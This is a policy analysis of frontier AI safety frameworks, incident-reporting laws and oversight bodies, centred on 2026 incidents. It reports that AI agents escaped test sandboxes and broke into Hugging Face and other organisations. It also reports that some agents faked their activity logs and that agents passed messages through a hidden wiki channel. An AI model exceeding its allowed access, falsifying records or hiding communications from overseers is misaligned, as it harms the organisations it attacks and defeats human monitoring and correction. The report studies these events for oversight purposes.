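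The other weak areas are harder to fix. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, a weakness that matters given what OpenAI's long-running model did. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable limits. For loss of control over a model, companies typically describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they will apply.

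Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks against a deliberately high benchmark, so an 18% score does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A company with strong private practices but a thin document would score badly. The grading also depended more on whether a framework contained a commitment than on whether the commitment was good, so a company could score well for having clear thresholds even if they were far too high. Reasonable graders could disagree about individual scores. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

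These limits matter less for this question than for a judgement on the companies. Under the state laws, the attorney general can hold a company to what it wrote but not to its unwritten practices, however good they are, so the written text is the right thing to grade.

Other scorecards also cover companies' wider safety practices. These include AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, uses 33 indicators in six areas and extends well beyond frameworks. The choice of method can change the ranking a lot. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on some points. SaferAI's grades are therefore a better guide to what a company has promised, and the broader indices are a better guide to how it behaves, as far as outsiders can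 see. None of them can establish whether the safeguards work inside the company.

### Do companies keep their promises?

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. This is about the easiest safety promise to keep, and the easiest for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had done so and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

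xAI did publish a framework, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the accompanying report on test results that it had promised. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained any. These examples do not tell us how often companies break their word in general, since outsiders rarely see enough to count the promises kept.

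SB 53 was meant to deter companies from breaking such promises, and the first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated its safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

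The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, this required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work. OpenAI did not appear to have them. The company replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

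The framework's text partly supports both sides, but on balance it favours the Midas Project. Its table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk, which supports OpenAI's position. But the next column, on required safeguards, includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and does not repeat that condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

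However, OpenAI wrote in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that it was applying the High label even though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. A company that expects to be sued whenever it applies a threshold early might wait until it is certain, which would make everyone less safe.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A ruling would help settle who interprets an unclear framework. OpenAI published its own interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so it clarified the rule as it applied it. If courts accept that, a company can loosen a promise without amending it.

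The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. If a developer promises to halt training when a model passes a stated score, the attorney general can prove in court that it broke the promise far more easily than if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures". Unless the state can reject a vague framework, the best advice a company's lawyers can give may be to promise less.

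### When a company rewrites the promise

Companies have to revise their frameworks as their models change. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking AI persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower category, but it also gave AI self-improvement its own category and explained the changes in a log. A revision deserves more suspicion if it relaxes a requirement just before the requirement would apply to a model, especially if the company gives no reason. xAI's deletion of its thresholds fits that description.

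Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the most important case, because its Responsible Scaling Policy had earned the highest score in SaferAI's grading. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3 of the policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

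There are sensible reasons for such a condition. If the most careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will build the dangerous models at about the same time anyway. The company that stopped will lose revenue, staff and influence over its rivals. Stating the condition openly is also more honest than making a pledge that no company would keep under pressure.

But under this condition, no company has to stop in a close race, the situation people worry about most, because no company has a significant lead. Each company also judges for itself whether it has such a lead. The newsletter Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

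OpenAI's framework has a related escape clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempted attacks and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. Attackers would already be using the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering that 95% to 60% added little risk. A third company could then make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

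Without an outside authority, it is also hard to judge companies' conclusions when they differ. In mid-August 2026, after OpenAI had paused some of its training, Anthropic said that its most capable models required no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they had different models, but no state official had the job of checking.

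SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework publicly but does not prevent them. How much of a company's voluntary policy the law covers is also uncertain, because the two leading developers now have separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded the company's older policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could argue that only the legal document binds it. If a court agreed, the company's strongest promises might be unenforceable.

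The companies' own behaviour therefore supports a common minimum. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, which is a reason to examine the details of what it proposes.

### Safety cases before training continues

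On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

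A safety case goes further than a capability threshold because work must stop unless the evidence supports carrying on, whereas under a threshold it continues unless a test reveals danger. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If testers suspect that a model is hiding some of its abilities but cannot prove it, training might proceed under a threshold but would not under a serious safety case.

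The proposed guidelines are fairly concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Developers would attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train, to find weaknesses before a model does.
- They would set limits on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work above them.
- They would store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

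*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, training would pause automatically.

All of these managers work for the developer, so a veto would take courage when the company may be falling behind its competitors. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or releases the finished model, whereas nuclear safety cases cover a system's whole life.

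By 18 November OpenAI had moved some way beyond the proposal. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. But it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and SaferAI marked companies down for this sort of wording.

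The state laws could make part of this enforceable. If OpenAI wrote into its legal framework that no frontier training run may continue without an approved safety case, California's attorney general could sue if the company continued a run without one. Suing over a weak safety case would be much harder, because the state has no standard of its own to compare it with.

Britain's AI Security Institute has started work that might eventually inform formal technical standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, it concluded that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that dangers emerge during development. It plans to work out better practices with developers. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements, so a legislature would still have to make any resulting standard binding.

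## How did the laws perform in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, with little human supervision. The break-ins were the first practical test of the new incident-reporting rules, and the rules did poorly. California's SB 53 did not require a report on any of the break-ins. The EU's AI Act probably required one in the best-known case, but that depends on an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

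### Three incidents and their dates

Over the weekend of 11 July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to block and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the sequence of events.

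OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, unaware that its own agents were behind it. The software developer Simon Willison relays the company's chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

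The Australian case began earlier but became public later. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach later that month after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, as Dar (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*.

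Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during hacking exercises, the first in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic says it started its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

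| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told authorities | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | Late September |
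| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | European Commission, before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July | 30 July |

It is debatable when OpenAI "knew" about the Hugging Face attack. It understood this particular attack on 20 July, but Mission Local reports that it had detected irregular activity by its agents as early as May. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, whereas Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period reaches back to May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits make their 91-page report poor evidence of what the company should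 have noticed, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

### Which laws required a report about Hugging Face?

The table applies each rule to the breach and counts its deadline from 20 July, the latest plausible date for OpenAI's discovery.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Closest definition | Did it cover the breach? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on its wording alone | Yes | Serious harm to property | Probably not | "Without undue delay" |
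| EU AI Act as the Commission reads it, with the Code of Practice | Yes | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | 25 July |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Deception that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | No, according to the state | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same answer as California | 23 July |

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. Only the fourth kind, deception, could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) split this fourth kind into three conditions and doubted that the breach met all of them.

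1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood have since found that some of them faked parts of their own activity logs, so this condition now looks met.
2. **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing whether agents could hack targets inside a closed environment. It had not designed the test to provoke deception, or an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met too.
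3. **The deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena found this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach was a long way from the 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage that the laws have in mind. Against that, the laws' definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, on a small scale.

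California's emergency office interpreted the law narrowly. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not supposed to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but it is hard to see the purpose of the deception clause if it doesn't cover an attack on another company by hundreds of agents, some of which falsified the record.

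The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though as its author he has an obvious interest in saying so.

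Arnold and Llerena also object more generally that a developer has to settle difficult questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it owes the state a report, even though reports are meant to help settle them. California would also have learned very little from a report, and less than it could from the 37 pages OpenAI published voluntarily. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a legal analysis that also examines SB 53, lists what a developer must provide: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

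New York and Illinois share California's definition, so their laws would have given the same answer with a shorter deadline.

The European rules came closer, but the Act defines a "serious incident" with finished AI products in mind. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and LawAI notes that lawyers tend to read this as damage to physical objects, in which case the Act would not have required OpenAI to report what happened.

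The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. Most of the examples in the guidelines suggest an attack on a model, but they also mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires a report if a model "directly or indirectly" led to such a breach. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since the reporting duty exists to keep regulators informed about severe risks. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

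OpenAI seems to have met the Code's five-day deadline. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The public does not know whether those first contacts counted as formal reports. Reporting carries little legal risk in itself, because the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

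Much still depends on how the company itself reads the rules, as OpenAI's other incidents show. In May its agents flooded a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

OpenAI did report an incident in which its agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another for two months in the spring, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay". It's also unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied,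 since the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that near misses count when they point to a materially higher risk, which would bring cases like this one within the rules.

### Does the EU Act cover a model that is still under test?

The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. According to OpenAI's technical report, a highly capable, internal-only research model primarily drove the intrusion. If the Act doesn't cover such models, a developer could lose control of its most powerful system and have no legal duties to the EU for it.

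LawAI gives two arguments that the reporting duty could still apply to the Hugging Face incident. The first relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Because a model only has to contribute "indirectly", Sol's involvement could trigger the duty, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model as well. The second argument is that a developer who intends to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, and only enforcement has to wait for the launch. This argument would not cover a model that the developer never intends to release.

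Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, quotes a broader answer from an unnamed Commission official. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This compromise is sensible in some respects. The Act requires developers to test their models by attacking them, and they might test less if the tests could create reportable incidents. But the duty to report begins only once containment has failed and somebody in Europe has felt the effects, so a model that nearly escaped would not count. The Medicare breach might not count either, because it involved an unreleased model and an Australian portal.

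Developers could also challenge the official's test in court, because a model can affect a market without being placed on it. Even LawAI, which favours a broad reading, is unsure that the Act can cover purely internal models. Punto Informatico expects the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies to be about this point. Until a court rules, whether a developer reports will probably depend on how cautious its lawyers are.

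### The EU has asked questions but has not announced an investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

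More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright and training data. The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, the use of outside evaluators, and how companies monitor a model after release. None of these topics was specific to the summer's break-ins.

In November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported her comments to journalists in Lisbon. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many took place in Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new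 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen acknowledged that the incident reports companies had filed did not give the Commission an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Punto Informatico and some other outlets describe the EU's requests for information as an investigation. That is right in the ordinary sense, since officials are trying to find out what happened and whether the companies complied, but the EU does not appear to have opened an investigation in the legal sense. Mondaq describes a request for information as a preliminary tool that comes before formal compliance proceedings. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information and that opening investigations was "also possible", which suggests she had not yet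 opened one. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November still described the Commission as gathering information.

The Commission announces formal investigations when it opens them. In January 2026 it opened one into X over its Grok tool under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By early December, it had announced no comparable investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act.

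### The American and Australian inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, even though the state's emergency office had decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI might have broken a promise in its safety framework, or a different law, without having had a reportable incident. Virkkunen said that several other American states were investigating too.

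The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local. Prosecutors could try using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks there is a plausible case, but courts would first have to decide difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility when an AI agent does the hacking.

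Australia had no AI incident law to apply, so its inquiry has been mostly political. The government set up a taskforce on the breaches, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone, but now accepted that it was better to give a partial warning at once (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The government is considering whether to make companies report AI-related cybersecurity incidents and whether the breach was illegal under existing law.

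The public questioning seems to have had some effect. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the week before, OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The company had taken at least ten days to tell the federal government about the Medicare hack.

### Detection came before reporting, and mostly by luck

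No regulator discovered any of the three incidents in the first table, or the messages on the German wiki. Hugging Face's staff caught the intruders in July. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its own records. Outside researchers found the wiki messages. If Hugging Face's security team had been weaker, the Medicare and Anthropic break-ins might still be unknown. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

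The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how hard people have looked. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find its three cases (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In October it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, which no regulator could plausibly search without the company's help.

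A reporting deadline doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner, because the clock starts only when the developer knows. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, it was unaware of the breach for 44 to 74 of those days, then knew about it for the remaining 10 to 40 without disclosing it. New York's 72-hour limit could have removed most of the delay after discovery, but none of the longer delay before it. Anthropic published six days after discovery, but by then its earliest incident was about three months old.

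For this reason LawAI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, as well as widening the definition of an incident. Without that requirement, a broader duty to report might reward companies for not looking. LawAI also wants the definition to be based on observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

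### The companies responded faster than the governments

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it suspected a problem. OpenAI added an alarm that goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and began notifying victims earlier. No authority ordered either company to do these things, and a company under less public pressure might have done less.

The Commission has stronger powers than any other authority involved but has so far used only the mildest. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urges the Commission to follow up its requests by using the rest of its powers, which include evaluating models itself, fining companies and removing models from the market. There is a decent argument for patience. The Commission could not fine these companies before 2 August, most of the incidents happened earlier, and the law on models still being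 tested is unsettled. If the Commission lost an early case on that point, it could have less authority over internal models than it claims now.

It is harder to defend giving the laws more time when the missing information is this basic. In November the AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where. A working reporting system would already have provided those facts.

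## Who can check the companies' claims, and how reliable are the checks?

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and test its models, but only about 38 people work in the unit that would do this. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but no right to test companies' models. Most outside checking therefore still happens on terms the company accepts. Better access would solve only part of the problem, because the tests are becoming less reliable as models improve.

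### Staff, money and access

| Body | Size | Can it insist on access? | Main output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety unit | Yes, to documents, models and staff | Requests for information since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | No | Tests before release; a report on trends in AI capabilities and safeguards |
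| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $10 million a year | No | Tests before release; work on standards for AI agents |
| New York's centre at Binghamton University | Over 80 contributing scientists | No | Newly launched |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Private non-profits | No, they negotiate access | Model tests, incident investigations, research on testing |

Counts of the AI Office's safety unit staff vary slightly. The lowest is 36, from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, on the Croatian site tportal, gave 37, and a Commission official told Soares (2026) 38 for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence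 Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Another 34 work on regulation and compliance.

The unit will probably grow. Soares reports that 38 more posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gave the impression that the new staff were about to start work. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, also expects the growth in 2027, with about 40 new posts across the safety and compliance units.

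If the safety unit divided its 38 people equally among the 12 developers whose frameworks SaferAI graded, each developer would get about three. Three people can read a company's reports and ask good questions, but they can't examine how the company works. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. tportal reports that the unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the rules.

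The Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for people who work with AI companies to report violations confidentially. A useful tip from an employee could save a small team months of searching. The Office may also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP.

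The Office also relies on the outside evaluators whom companies hire under the Code of Practice, but it has not settled who qualifies. In July 2026 it showed specialists from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring evaluators on expertise and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, presents the result as a current view that may change. By then, the Code had recommended such evaluators for more than a year.

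Britain's institute is better placed to do the testing itself. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including people from leading AI companies. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million presumably covers several years. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

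This money has paid for some of the better public evidence on safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the institute's report of December 2025. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The safeguards have improved, but they would not stop a determined attacker, who can spend several hours on the task. Measurements of this kind could eventually show whether a safety system works.

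The institute does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, and it sees them before release only under voluntary agreements. This arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when Politico reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* relays that report and quotes a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the company released it.

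Access then improved, at least in part. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not list them all, and he accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A bigger budget would not have helped the institute test Mythos 5.1.

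CAISI, the American counterpart, gets just $10 million a year, according to Mint. It works close to the companies and their government, and Politico reported that the White House wanted American testing to come first. But no comprehensive federal law requires developers to cooperate, so CAISI could also lose its access if a company or an administration changed its mind.

More than 80 scientists contribute to the work of New York's centre, which can use computers belonging to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it could not have tested the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

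The non-profits often get more access to the companies than the state centre can. Developers usually grant it through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. METR and Redwood Research accepted such limits when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the contract to a less demanding competitor.

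### Ten countries out of 24, on a generous definition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, gives a more optimistic picture of how many countries can check AI systems. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Beijing's AI safety institute led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writers came from the conference and Chinese research institutions, and the contributors included SaferAI as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

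Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on each one. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries, which leaves less room to flatter any one government.

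Ten of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers, S and A, for independent verification, but only six did for incident reporting and five for the ability to control how companies deploy AI. Countries did better on rules and institutions, where 51% of assessments reached the top two tiers, than on verification and compliance, where 36% did. This fits the pattern in Europe and America, where legislators wrote the duties first and are still arranging the checks.

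But a country can reach tier A for independent verification quite easily. It needs a formal assessment scheme, which can be voluntary, and either continuing supervision or one official finding published since 2024 about a particular AI system or organisation. A government could qualify by certifying one company that volunteered. The system doesn't have to be a frontier model, so a scheme for checking much simpler AI products could count.

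EU law also counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so the powers of one office in Brussels can raise the scores of three countries. Some scores could instead be too low, because the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, and some checks are confidential. On balance, probably fewer than ten of these countries can verify a frontier developer's claims against its will.

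### What an auditor could say at each level

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose make it easier to tell a light check from a serious one. Suppose a developer claims that it constantly monitors every model it runs that could carry out a serious cyberattack, including models only its staff use. An auditor could conclude more or less about this claim depending on the level of the audit.

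At level 1, which gives limited assurance, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. The team tests the system by sending requests and examining the answers, and can switch off some filters. It also reads a few internal documents. The auditor could report that the system showed no ability to carry out serious attacks under standard tests, or that it showed such an ability and the company produced a monitoring policy. For every other model, the auditor would have to rely on the company's claims. A level 1 audit can also miss abilities that appear only with skilful prompting.

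Level 2 gives moderate assurance and takes months. The auditors see some of the models' inner workings, samples of the training logs, and records of how the company made its decisions. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They could say that monitoring worked on every model they sampled, and that the engineers' accounts matched the written policy. They would still be assuming that nobody was actively deceiving them and that the sample was representative, so they would miss an unmonitored model outside the sample.

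A level 3 audit gives high assurance and is closer to permanent supervision. Several accredited teams stay for years, with full access to all the models and the authority to investigate anything. They account for the company's computing power, so a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the records. Someone other than the company pays them. They could say that no model above an agreed size had run unmonitored at any time that year. They would be wrong if the company had corrupted the monitoring equipment, or if several parties had conspired.

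At level 4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is well-resourced and trying to cheat. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, verify cryptographic records of what each chip has done, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. The auditors could then say that they would have found even a small unmonitored model if the company had tried to hide one. Agreements between rival countries may need this much certainty.

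| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

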